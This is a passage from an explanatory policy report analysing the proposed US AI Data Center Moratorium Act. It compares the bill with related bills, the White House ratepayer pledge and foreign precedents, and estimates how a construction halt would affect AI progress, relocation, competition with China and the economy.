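Developers around Amsterdam could still finish projects that had permission, or build elsewhere in the Netherlands. In 2021 the town of Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, approved a huge data center campus for Meta. Nobody has shown that Amsterdam's pause led Meta to go there, and other American companies had already chosen rural Dutch sites. But public backlash against the campus led to the national halt, and Meta dropped the project. Despite its new rules, Amsterdam decided in 2025 to admit no data centers beyond those already approved.

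In Ireland, data centers' share of metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office, even though Dublin was closed to new connections for most of that time. Companies that already had contracts kept building and filled up their existing sites. Some developers applied to the gas network instead, to generate their own power, and the Irish government objected that this was against its climate policy. It is hard to establish how much investment went to other countries.

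In all three places, stricter rules followed the pause. Electricity use did not fall quickly, because each government let existing sites keep running and Ireland honored contracts it had already signed. An American halt that exempted projects under construction would probably have a similarly delayed effect.

These cases are a poor guide to what would happen if the whole United States stopped building data centers. A company that could not build in Singapore or Dublin could serve many of the same customers from Johor or Frankfurt, and the pauses barely changed the world's supply of compute. The United States has so much of that supply that other countries would struggle to replace it quickly, although some construction would move abroad. The pauses in Singapore and Amsterdam also began before ChatGPT, when a year's delay hurt a company less. None of these governments was trying to slow AI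 or protect jobs, so their experience is no evidence that a halt would do either.

### The White House pledge

The other alternative to a halt is to make companies pay for their power. On 4 March 2026, President Trump announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) called the pledge "a much better approach to affordability" than Sanders's proposed halt, which it described as a "total ban".

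According to the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" the new power generation they need and to pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they used the electricity. The last promise would help protect a utility's other customers if a data center closed early.

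The pledge is weak on enforcement. The proclamation says the companies will negotiate "voluntarily", and it includes no penalty for breaking the promises and no procedure for checking them. State regulators set most retail rates, so what a company pays depends on the contract it signs in each state. The Associated Press' *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity costs* (2026) noted in its headline that Trump offered few details.

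The pledge also has a timing problem. Perkins Coie, a law firm, reads it as a promise to add generating capacity instead of competing with other customers for existing supply. But a data center can open years before the power plant meant to supply it. Until that plant opens, the data center would raise prices for everyone in a market like PJM's, even if it paid its own bill in full.

In July the administration announced more than 200 additional signatories, mostly from the power and data center industries. The White House's *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) reported that the pledge covered 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure measures the electricity signatories deliver, not the number of data centers with binding contracts. The White House also listed savings, including more than $100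 a year for a typical household served by Southern Company in Georgia, but did not say what bills would have been without the data centers. Its Louisiana example was that Meta would pay the full cost of connecting its data center. Connection is only part of the cost, because the local utility is also building gas plants for the site, and those plants should outlast its 15-year contract with Meta.

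### The GRID Act

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut proposed a much stricter rule in February 2026. Their *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act*, or GRID Act, would require private data centers that need 20 MW or more to get all their energy, including backup power, from sources separate from the grid, starting 180 days after it became law.

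Data centers already running on grid power could stay connected for up to ten years if they held a certificate from the Department of Energy. To get one, the owner would have to show the department that the center did not raise other customers' rates, or pay credits to offset the increase. Each certificate would last one year. Breaking the rule would cost at least $1 million a day.

The bill counts a data center as existing only if it has begun operating. A company with a half-finished building and a signed grid contract would therefore have to find its own power plant before opening. Although the word "moratorium" does not appear in the GRID Act, the bill could delay much of the industry for years because of the backlog for gas turbines.

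Leaving the grid also has costs for other people. An off-grid data center cannot help pay for existing power lines, as a new customer sometimes does, and it needs spare generators that sit idle most of the time. Many sites would burn gas bought in the same market that utilities use, so they could still raise household bills by pushing up gas prices.

The fine would also affect small and large data centers unequally. A million dollars a day is $365 million a year, which would ruin a 20 MW center but is small next to the tens of billions of dollars that companies spend on a 1 GW campus. But the bill sets the daily fine as a minimum, so the government could ask for more.

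### The Schiff bill

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff of California would keep data centers on the grid but set conditions for joining it. His *Energy Cost Fairness and Reliability Act of 2026* covers sites with peak demand above 50 MW, and lets regulators combine the demand of facilities at one site so that a developer cannot avoid the rule by splitting a project.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power lines, would have a year to write the rules. A large customer could connect only if it arranged new power generation that matched its needs at the times it used power. It would also have to sign a binding agreement to cut its demand when the grid was short of power, either by switching to batteries or by moving work to another region. It would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades its connection required, with no refunds. An existing power plant could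 not stop supplying its other customers to serve a data center unless a replacement was connected.

Requiring data centers to cut their demand is the most promising part of the bill, because grids are built for the few hours a year when demand is highest. If a data center uses no grid power in those hours, the utility needs fewer new plants and lines. However, inference for users is harder to interrupt than training, and an operator loses money when expensive chips sit idle.

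The bill would do little about data centers that are already connected, and states would still set retail rates. FERC's rules would take at least a year, and companies could then fight them in court. Speculative projects have already cost PJM's customers billions of dollars. The bill would require proof that a project is serious before a grid operator could count it, but only in "at least 1 category" of forecast, so an operator might apply that test to one forecast and base its capacity auction on another.

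### Why these ideas have not replaced the call for a halt

Making data centers pay has support in both parties, but Congress has not agreed on how. The House passed a Republican bill on data center energy costs, but a Senate Democrat blocked it on 17 September 2026 because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Republican Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had sponsored the Senate version, and Trump had said he would sign it.

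Hawley once wanted to leave the question to local voters, but he has since gone further than his own bill. After heavy Republican losses in the November 2026 elections, he urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority, and his plans included a moratorium on data centers, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that he agreed with Hawley that companies should not pass their costs on to other customers, but he called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response".

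## The Moratorium Act, clause by clause

Sanders had been calling for a moratorium for three months before he set out what it would cover and how it would end. He introduced the Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026 as its only Senate sponsor. The bill has four sections: a title, a list of findings, the moratorium, and a ban on exporting AI hardware.

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Besides McGovern and Tlaib, the U.S. Congress record lists Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, Adelita Grijalva of Arizona, Terri Sewell of Alabama, Jesús García of Illinois, Daniel Goldman of New York, Steve Cohen of Tennessee and André Carson of Indiana. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists five more cosponsors by the end of August, and others spoke in support of the bill in November.

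The two versions have the same wording. The findings in Sanders's version give the net worth of several billionaires "as of the date of introduction of this Act", and the draft that Ocasio-Cortez posted in June still has the March figures.

The sponsors described the bill differently. In his announcement, Sanders listed "the future of humanity" among the things harmful AI products threaten. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists "long-term economic and social stability" instead, although her bill still mentions the future of humanity. The cosponsors gave more practical reasons. Carson talked about grocery, gas and housing costs in the Office of Rep. André Carson's *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill* (2026), and the Office of Rep. Terri Sewell's *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation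 to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026) stressed water demand in Alabama.

A week after the bill was introduced in the House, the Energy and Commerce Committee was preparing to vote on other data center legislation. A moratorium was "not on the table", according to Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*.

### The findings

Many bills open with findings, which explain why Congress is acting. They don't require anyone to do anything, though a court may consult them when the rest of a law is unclear. The findings in Sanders's bill are almost entirely quotations from technology executives and AI researchers.

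The first ten are warnings. They include the job forecasts Sanders had been quoting for months and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also include Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison's prediction of AI surveillance under which "citizens will be on their best behavior". Sanders also repeated two loose claims from his February speech, one about Amazon's 600,000 workers and the other about the size of Meta's Louisiana site.

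Only the Louisiana finding is about a data center's physical effects. Sanders wrote that the site would use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. He included nothing about water, noise or household bills, so the findings support slowing AI much more strongly than they support protecting a town from a data center.

The other six findings are meant to show that AI leaders have themselves called for regulation and "reasonable pauses", but some of the quotations are weaker. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if other countries did too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asks for coordination and regulation in the quoted passage but does not mention a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter of March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. None of these people was asking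 for a halt to construction. Still, the quotations show that several heads of AI companies consider slowing down reasonable under some conditions, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea as ignorant of the technology.

### Which data centers the bill covers

The bill has two tests, and a site that meets either one is an AI data center:

- the site is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale"; or
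- the site exceeds 20 MW, and it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts (kW) to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

A rack is a tall cabinet that holds servers. The 20 MW threshold can be measured by the site's rated capacity or its peak load, so a site rated at 20 MW would meet it even if it used less power. Liquid cooling counts only if the liquid reaches individual components or the hardware is immersed in it. Many ordinary data centers use chilled water to cool the air in the room, which would not count.

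The first test depends on what the computers are doing, which is hard to see from outside, while the second uses physical features that an inspector could check. The table applies both tests to three hypothetical sites.

| Invented site | AI at scale? | Over 20 MW? | 20 kW racks or liquid cooling? | Does the bill apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 MW site running AI models | Probably | No | Yes | Probably |
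| 30 MW air-cooled storage site with racks of up to 8 kW | No | Yes | No | No |
| 30 MW site with liquid-cooled chips | Makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The 15 MW site is too small for the second test, so whether the bill covers it depends on the words "at scale", which the bill does not define. A current Lenovo AI rack with 72 Nvidia GPUs draws about 136 kW. If cooling and other equipment add 30%, the site could run about 85 of these racks, or roughly 6,100 GPUs. It would be hard to argue that this is not AI at scale. It is less clear whether a university with 200 GPUs would qualify.

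The bill doesn't cover the storage site because its racks use little power. But the site might meet the first test if it held training data for an AI company, since someone could argue that it was being used to develop AI models. Adding wiring for one powerful rack may also be enough to bring the whole site under the bill, which refers to "a single server rack".

The bill covers the liquid-cooled site whatever its computers do, even if they only forecast the weather. It has no exemption for scientific research, hospitals or the armed forces.

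Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, reduces the definition to 20 MW or more. That reading would exempt the 15 MW AI site and cover the storage site, whereas the bill would probably do the opposite.

### How well the 20 kW line separates AI from other computing

An AI rack like Lenovo's draws nearly seven times the limit, so the second test will cover large modern AI sites, but it will also cover some ordinary ones. According to the Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), a worldwide survey of operators, 39% of data centers have at least one rack of 20 kW or more, though racks that powerful are the most common type in only 11%. Asked what their densest racks were for, 59% of operators named business software such as databases, 21% named training generative AI models, and 21% named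 running them (operators could give several answers).

Many of those sites would be under 20 MW and therefore exempt. The survey does not show how many sites meet both parts of the test, and only about a quarter of its respondents were in the United States or Canada.

A higher limit would better separate AI sites from ordinary data centers. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that business software is the main reason for dense racks up to 50 kW, while scientific computing and AI training are the main reasons above that. A 50 kW limit would spare more ordinary data centers, but it would miss some AI sites with older equipment unless they met the "at scale" test.

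The 20 kW limit will also catch more ordinary sites as servers become more powerful. Donnellan and colleagues report that the typical rack averages just over 11 kW. A survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, put the average at 27 kW, up from 16 kW a year earlier, according to Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?*. The surveys reached different operators and may have asked different questions. If AFCOM's figure is closer to the truth, the average rack is already over the limit.

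Developers could not avoid the bill by dividing a campus into small buildings. The bill would count buildings on adjacent or "otherwise connected" sites as one data center if the same company or companies under common control own or operate them. Three neighboring 10 MW buildings with one owner would count as 30 MW. But AI companies also link distant campuses by fiber-optic cable to train a single model, and the bill leaves unclear whether those sites are "connected".

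### What would stop, and what could continue

Under the bill, the construction or upgrading of AI data centers could not "commence or proceed" from the day it became law. The word "proceed" seems to cover work already under way, so a developer with a half-finished building would have to stop, even with every permit and a signed contract for power. Amsterdam's pause was much milder because it let developers finish projects that already had permission.

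Troutman told developers to consider who would pay for idle workers, stored equipment and longer insurance coverage if a moratorium stopped their projects. Some developers would probably demand compensation from the government. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it left room for claims based on the facts of each case. A developer whose half-built project had stopped indefinitely might have a stronger claim than those landowners did.

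Existing data centers could keep running. Their operators could serve more users or train larger models on the chips they already had, because the bill regulates construction and upgrades but does not limit how the computers are used.

The hardest question is what counts as an upgrade. *Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes a halt to the construction or upgrading of "all new AI data center projects", but the bill also covers upgrades to existing centers. Adding a hall would surely count. Replacing old servers with faster ones might too, since the definition of a data center includes its equipment and server racks. A third of the operators in the Uptime Institute's survey replace their servers at least every three years, so the question would come up often.

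If replacing servers counts as an upgrade, AI companies would have to keep using aging chips, and their computing capacity might shrink as equipment failed. Otherwise, they could put much faster chips into their existing buildings, and total compute could keep growing during the halt. This is one of the details that matters most to how much the bill would slow AI, and Congress could settle it with a short definition.

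### The conditions for lifting the halt

Construction could resume only after Congress passed one or more laws to "ensure" the eight outcomes in the table. The first three concern AI in general, and the other five apply only to data centers that companies build or upgrade after the moratorium.

| Condition | What is fairly easy to check | What people could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of AI products before release | Whether an approval system exists | What counts as a product, and how to prove it safe |
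| Policies to prevent job displacement by AI | Whether there are such policies | Whether they must prevent every loss, and which losses AI caused |
| AI companies' wealth shared with the public | Whether there is a tax, dividend or public stake | How much sharing is enough |
| No increase in consumers' bills | What the operator pays for power and grid connections | What bills would have been without the data center |
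| No harm to the environment or climate | Emissions, water use and air quality | Whether any harm at all is acceptable |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a project | The result of a vote | Who belongs to an affected community |
| No government subsidy | Tax breaks written for data centers | General tax breaks, and cheap public land or power |
| Union jobs with strong labor standards | Wages, apprenticeships and labor agreements | Whether permanent jobs must be union jobs |

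The phrase "safe and effective" in the approval condition comes from drug regulation. A drug company has to show that a medicine works for a particular disease at a particular dose. A chatbot has no single purpose, so a regulator would have to choose which of its many uses to test. The regulator would also have to make sure that a product did not threaten "the future of humanity", and researchers have no accepted test for that. The bill does not define an AI product, so the condition might apply to a spam filter as well as to the most powerful models.

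The condition on jobs would be even harder to verify. The Stanford researchers had payroll records for millions of workers and still could not say how much of the fall in young people's employment was due to AI. Congress could meet a loose version of the condition by passing a program intended to protect jobs, but a strict version would require it to stop companies from replacing any workers with AI. Retraining, the usual response to automation, might not qualify, because it helps people after they have lost their jobs.

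Congress could make the condition on bills workable by regulating who pays, instead of trying to calculate each data center's effect on prices. South Dakota did this in March 2026, according to *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026). Its law makes data center operators pay all the costs of supplying them with electricity and prohibits utilities from raising household rates to cover those costs. A regulator can check compliance from contracts and accounts. But such a law would not fully satisfy the Moratorium Act, because a data center that pays its own costs can still push up the market price of power.

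The companies that signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge made similar promises three weeks before Sanders introduced the bill. Sanders answered that voters needed more than voluntary assurances (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*).

Read literally, the environmental condition is impossible to meet. A new data center must not "harm the environment", but making its concrete and steel causes emissions. Congress would have to decide how much harm to tolerate. South Dakota's law again offers a more practical model, since a state water board limits each data center's water use and publishes how much the center uses.

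Local approval is easy to check once someone decides who gets a vote. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided that certain tax financing for projects costing more than $10 million needs the approval of a majority of the city's voters. That rule concerns only financing, whereas Sanders wants communities to be able to reject the data center itself. Communities outside the city may also have a claim, since a data center in Virginia can raise electricity bills in New Jersey. A broad reading of "affected" could therefore give a say to people several states away.

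The ban on subsidies is clearer, and it would change the industry greatly. Troutman counts 38 states that offer tax incentives for data centers, 28 of which were considering bills to end or reduce them. Virginia, for example, exempts qualifying operators from sales tax on computer equipment. Congress would have to find a way to stop states from granting such exemptions, or bar any company that accepted one from building data centers.

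The labor condition is the most precise. Prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements (contracts with unions that set the terms for a whole construction project) have established meanings. *Section by Section* refers to union labor for construction and upgrades, but the bill's phrase "creates union jobs" could also cover the people who later run the data center. Those workers would normally decide for themselves whether to join a union.

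### Why the halt has no end date

To restart construction, a law would have to meet all of these conditions and also include a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". If Congress created an approval agency, taxed AI companies and protected household bills but left out that provision, the halt would continue.

That provision gives Congress the final decision on whether the conditions have been met, which avoids years of lawsuits over words like "ensure". It also means the conditions don't legally bind Congress. One Congress cannot prevent a later one from changing its laws, so a future majority could end the moratorium with a one-sentence bill that includes none of the safeguards. The conditions would still matter politically, because members who voted for that bill would have to explain why they had dropped the safeguards.

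Sanders probably left out an end date to give the companies that most want to build data centers a strong reason to help pass the safeguards. If the moratorium had a fixed end date, companies could lobby against new laws until it expired.

Congress might fail to act, because a law ending the moratorium would have to clear the same hurdles as the bill itself. The Senate's 60-vote rule, which now helps opponents block the bill, would let 41 senators keep the halt in place once the bill became law. A deadlock would make the moratorium nearly permanent. The 2023 letter that Sanders quotes avoided part of this problem by asking for a pause of at least six months.

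Industry analysts Thompson and Richesin thought the bill's sweeping nature and "vague plan" suggested theatrics. The plan is vague about jobs and wealth, but much of the rest is specific enough for Congress to turn into law. A bill meant to become law soon would probably include an end date, or at least a way for an agency to let individual projects go ahead.

### Reports, inspections and missing penalties

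The Secretary of Energy would have to publish a quarterly report covering each AI data center's energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, air quality at the edge of the site, wastewater, waste heat, cooling chemicals and noise. The report would also include workers' pay, the number of temporary and permanent jobs, financing, and any agreements with governments or about land or utilities.

Thompson and Richesin say the bill's reporting requirement would essentially end nondisclosure agreements for AI data centers. The reports could therefore help settle the argument about who pays for new power lines. Congress could require them without halting construction, and they may be the most useful part of the bill for people who oppose the rest.

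But the list leaves out the information that would matter most for slowing AI. Operators would not have to report how many chips they had, how much compute they used or what models they were training. The list is only a minimum, so the Secretary could ask for more. The job figures would cover only people who work at the data center, not workers whom AI had replaced elsewhere.

Operators must also certify in each report that the data center has not used any federal, state or local subsidies. Many existing centers have used them, so their operators could not honestly certify this. The bill does not specify what would happen to those centers.

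To check the reports and enforce the halt, the Energy Department could issue subpoenas, demand written answers and inspect sites. It could also make future permits depend on compliance. That last power is limited because state and local governments issue most of the permits a data center needs, and the bill does not make them follow the department's decisions.

The bill sets no fines or prison terms for a company that keeps building. The government could probably ask a court to order the company to stop, and defying that order could bring penalties for contempt. This would take time, and the penalty would be uncertain until a judge ruled. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act, by contrast, sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. The lack of penalties is another sign that the Moratorium Act would need redrafting before it could work as a law, though that would be easy to fix.

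### The export ban

The bill would make the Commerce Department ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American halt. This would prevent companies that could not build in the United States from shipping their chips to such countries and building there. The announcement from Sanders's office says the ban would also stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build "an AI that destroys the planet".

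*Section by Section* describes a ban on "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware", but the bill is broader. It covers all semiconductors and any product that contains integrated circuits, including computers, networking equipment and storage systems, and it does not mention where they were made. However, the ban applies only if the hardware is for an AI data center or for training or running AI models at scale, so a company could still sell office laptops to France.

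The ban also covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A data center in Johor might therefore be unable to sell its used AI servers to a neighboring operator. The data center could keep using them, because the bill does not apply to hardware already in place. The bill also would not stop foreign companies from renting computing power in American data centers.

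The Moratorium Act defines "artificial intelligence data center" only for the section on construction, though the section on exports also uses the term. A court would probably apply the same definition to both, but exporters could not be sure.

Probably no country would qualify today. A country would need laws comparable to the whole list, including government approval of AI products, policies against job displacement, shared wealth, local control over data centers, union jobs and a ban on subsidies. The United States doesn't have these laws itself.

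The European Union's AI Act leaves developers to assess many of their own high-risk products and does not require companies to prevent job losses or share their wealth. This makes the EU a weaker candidate than the law's breadth and the strong unions in many member states might suggest. China comes closer on prior approval, because its regulators review many public chatbots before release, but it subsidizes data centers and does not allow independent unions.

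The bill does not define "comparable" or set out a procedure for deciding which countries qualify. The Secretary of Commerce would presumably make the first judgment. A lenient secretary could accept a country with strong AI safety rules and good labor laws, while a strict one could reject every country, including close allies such as Britain and Japan.

Some opponents of the moratorium worry mainly about China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", according to Daly. The export ban partly addresses this objection because it would keep American hardware out of new Chinese AI data centers, but it would not affect chips that China designs and makes itself.

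The export ban could also outlast the moratorium, because it has no end date of its own and does not depend on the moratorium. If Congress ended the moratorium without also repealing the ban, American companies could resume construction at home but still could not sell AI hardware to most of the world.

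## Would a halt slow AI, and what would it cost?

Sanders hopes a halt would slow American AI, and Fetterman's worry about China depends on it doing so. But companies improve their models both by adding compute and by finding better ways to use the compute they have, and the Moratorium Act would restrict only the first.

### How much progress comes from compute

Better methods include new algorithms, cleaner training data and new kinds of training. Their combined effect is called software progress, and researchers usually measure it by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. If the compute needed falls to a tenth, methods have improved tenfold. Multiplying this improvement by the growth in actual compute gives the growth in "effective compute".

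Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates in February 2026. Ho's best guess was that methods improve about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because companies often keep their training compute secret and models soon outgrow the tests used to compare them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher range of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It measures how little compute developers need to match a level of performance that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

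Spending on compute has also grown quickly, by fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Suppose a company's training compute grows fourfold a year and its methods improve tenfold a year. Its effective compute then grows 40-fold a year, and compute accounts for about 38% of that growth if every doubling counts equally. That share would be 67% if methods improved only twofold a year, and 26% if they improved fiftyfold.

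This calculation treats compute and methods as independent, which they probably aren't. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older one, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Some of the gains that seem to come from a steady stream of better methods may therefore come from running a few good ones at a larger scale. The evidence is thin, because the researchers had to extrapolate to runs about 100,000 times larger than their biggest experiments.

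But some recent progress has come without much more training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Training compute grew little over the year to February 2026, and Ho thinks better data explains much of the improvement in models during that time.

Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas, and many that work in small models fail in large ones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model on this assumption. It predicts the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete:

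future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

In the model, if compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon. The researchers checked one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but used different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, though it leveled off somewhat at the highest amounts. When the researchers applied OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows from about 2028, the projected arrival of AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time moved from 2029 to 2033.

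Those dates are already outdated, since time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month doubling the researchers assumed. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI takes over AI research and finds better methods without more compute. Ho thinks a shortage of compute would probably prevent that kind of runaway acceleration, but doesn't rule it out.

### A rough estimate of a two-year halt

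The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It sets American AI compute at 1 on the day the Moratorium Act becomes law and assumes that, without a halt, compute would keep growing 2.6-fold a year, the latest growth rate Epoch AI reports for AI computing capacity. The two middle columns show how far a halt would set developers back, depending on how fast methods improve.

| After two years | US AI compute | Delay if methods improve 3-fold a year | Delay if methods improve 10-fold a year | Main assumption |
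|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 6.8 | None | None | Growth continues at 2.6-fold a year |
| Halt, with chip replacement | 1.5 | 9 months | 6 months | A third of chips replaced each year; new chips do 40% more per watt each year |
| Halt, without replacement | 1.0 | 11 months | 7 months | No chips fail |

In the bottom row, methods improve threefold a year. After two years, effective compute would be 9 with a halt (1 × 3 × 3) and 61 without one (6.8 × 9). Without a halt, it would have reached 9 in about 13 months, so the halt would leave developers 11 months behind.

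The delay would be longer if better methods depend on growing compute. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would slow toward zero once compute stopped growing, and a two-year halt could delay it by close to two years.

AI companies could also shorten the delay by serving fewer users. *Data Centers* (Collyns, 2026), an article on the economics website EconoFact, cites a Deloitte estimate that inference (running trained models) takes about two-thirds of AI compute. If companies moved half of that to research, they would double the compute for training and experiments. That doubling equals about nine months of growth at the recent rate, but the companies would lose customer revenue.

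A milder law that let companies finish data centers already under construction would have much less effect in the first two years, because the largest sites take less than two years to build. Developers might also make up some of the delay after the halt. The bill does not stop anyone from building power plants, so they could have land and electricity ready when construction resumed.

A two-year halt would therefore probably delay AI by at least several months, and perhaps by more than a year. Whether that is long enough to be useful depends on what Congress does in that time.

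### Would the data centers go abroad?

These estimates assume that American companies could not get the missing compute elsewhere. Nat Purser of the technology policy group Public Knowledge predicted in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the companies would build data centers in "friendlier jurisdictions with weaker environmental standards". Purser pointed to Southeast Asia, where Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars, and to the Gulf, where governments see AI as a replacement for oil income. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) added India and the Nordic countries, which have cool climates and cheap electricity.

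OpenAI had already announced a 1 GW data center in the United Arab Emirates in July 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

Training is easier to move than inference. Collyns notes that a company can train a model wherever energy is cheap, but that services such as fraud detection and AI agents need data centers near their users to respond quickly. Canada would suit both training and inference for many American customers.

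The more serious obstacle is size. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that developers will complete 183 GW of new American data centers by 2032, or about 30 GW a year. Purser cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 GW to 3.3 GW in five years, an increase that American developers would match in about four weeks. A halt would send more money to the Gulf, but the region would need far more power plants, grid connections and skilled workers to replace even a tenth of the lost construction. Data centers already in the Gulf also face geopolitical trouble, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*.

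Sanders's bill would address relocation by banning the sending of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The ban may seem unenforceable because much of this hardware never passes through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. A server for Abu Dhabi can go straight there from an Asian factory.

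American law can still apply to such a shipment. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can control goods made abroad with American technology or software, and in 2022 it extended the rule to advanced AI chips. Legisletter's *S. 4214*, a summary of the bill, notes that the export ban borrows its definitions from the 2018 law that underlies the department's export controls. It is uncertain whether a court would read the ban as broadly as the existing rule, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming foreign-made hardware in the bill.

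Enforcement would still be difficult. Officials would have to track chips through resellers in dozens of countries, including allies that had lost access to them. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supplies essential chipmaking machines, would have to cooperate against the interests of their own companies. The ban could greatly reduce large, visible projects such as OpenAI's in the Emirates but would be less effective against small shipments.

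### China and the race

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called a moratorium a "surrender flag" to China, and Fetterman agreed (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*). Kimball argued in *A data center moratorium would be a gift to China* that the United States needs the rest of the world to adopt its AI to win the race. The export ban strengthens Kimball's objection, because countries that could no longer buy American hardware would have more reason to buy Chinese hardware.

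China starts well behind in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Huawei site would catch up in nearly three years if it grew 2.6-fold a year and Colossus 2 did not grow. Comparing single sites is a crude way to compare countries, but it suggests that a short halt would not give China the lead in compute, though a halt without an end date might.

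A lead in compute also doesn't guarantee a lead in models. Ho notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months, using less training compute. If a halt delayed American developers by nearly a year, they could therefore lose the lead in models long before China caught up in data centers.

Purser worries that prolonged export controls could push China to make better chips of its own. A reader replied on Asterisk that China was already trying as hard as it could to catch up, so the ban would change little, and that experts thought success was still years away. Purser agreed that American control over chips was weakening anyway, but saw that as a reason to reserve it for AI safety instead of using it for labor and environmental demands.

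Sanders rejects the idea that winning the AI race with China would make Americans safe. In his office's announcement, he treats the race itself as a danger. If nobody can control a very powerful AI, it makes little difference which country builds it. Fear of losing also gives each side a reason to skip precautions, so telling companies to hurry because of China increases the danger.

Sanders and his critics are partly worried about different dangers. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI can accept a smaller American lead in exchange for more time, but someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with powerful AI cannot. Sanders's argument works best if China slows down too, and the Moratorium Act gives China little reason to do so. The United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, so the threat of an export ban puts less pressure on China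 than on countries that can buy those chips freely.

### What a halt would do to the economy

The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in data centers and related technology, the American economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). His estimate added to fears that the end of the boom would mean a recession. But Furman also said that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps making up about half of the lost growth (Fortune, 2025).

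Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, has since produced a much lower estimate. He used a model that Federal Reserve staff rely on for forecasting to compare the actual economy with one in which data center investment had stayed on its earlier trend. He estimated that by the third quarter of 2026 the buildout had raised GDP by about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by 0.1 percentage point.

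The effect is small mainly because of imports. GDP measures what a country produces, so a server bought from Taiwan adds to investment but is then subtracted as an import. Data center spending had reached about 2.5% of GDP, 1.3 points above trend. Furman assumes that companies import 75% of the extra equipment and construction, including about 90% of the computers. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in American production (1.3 × 0.25).

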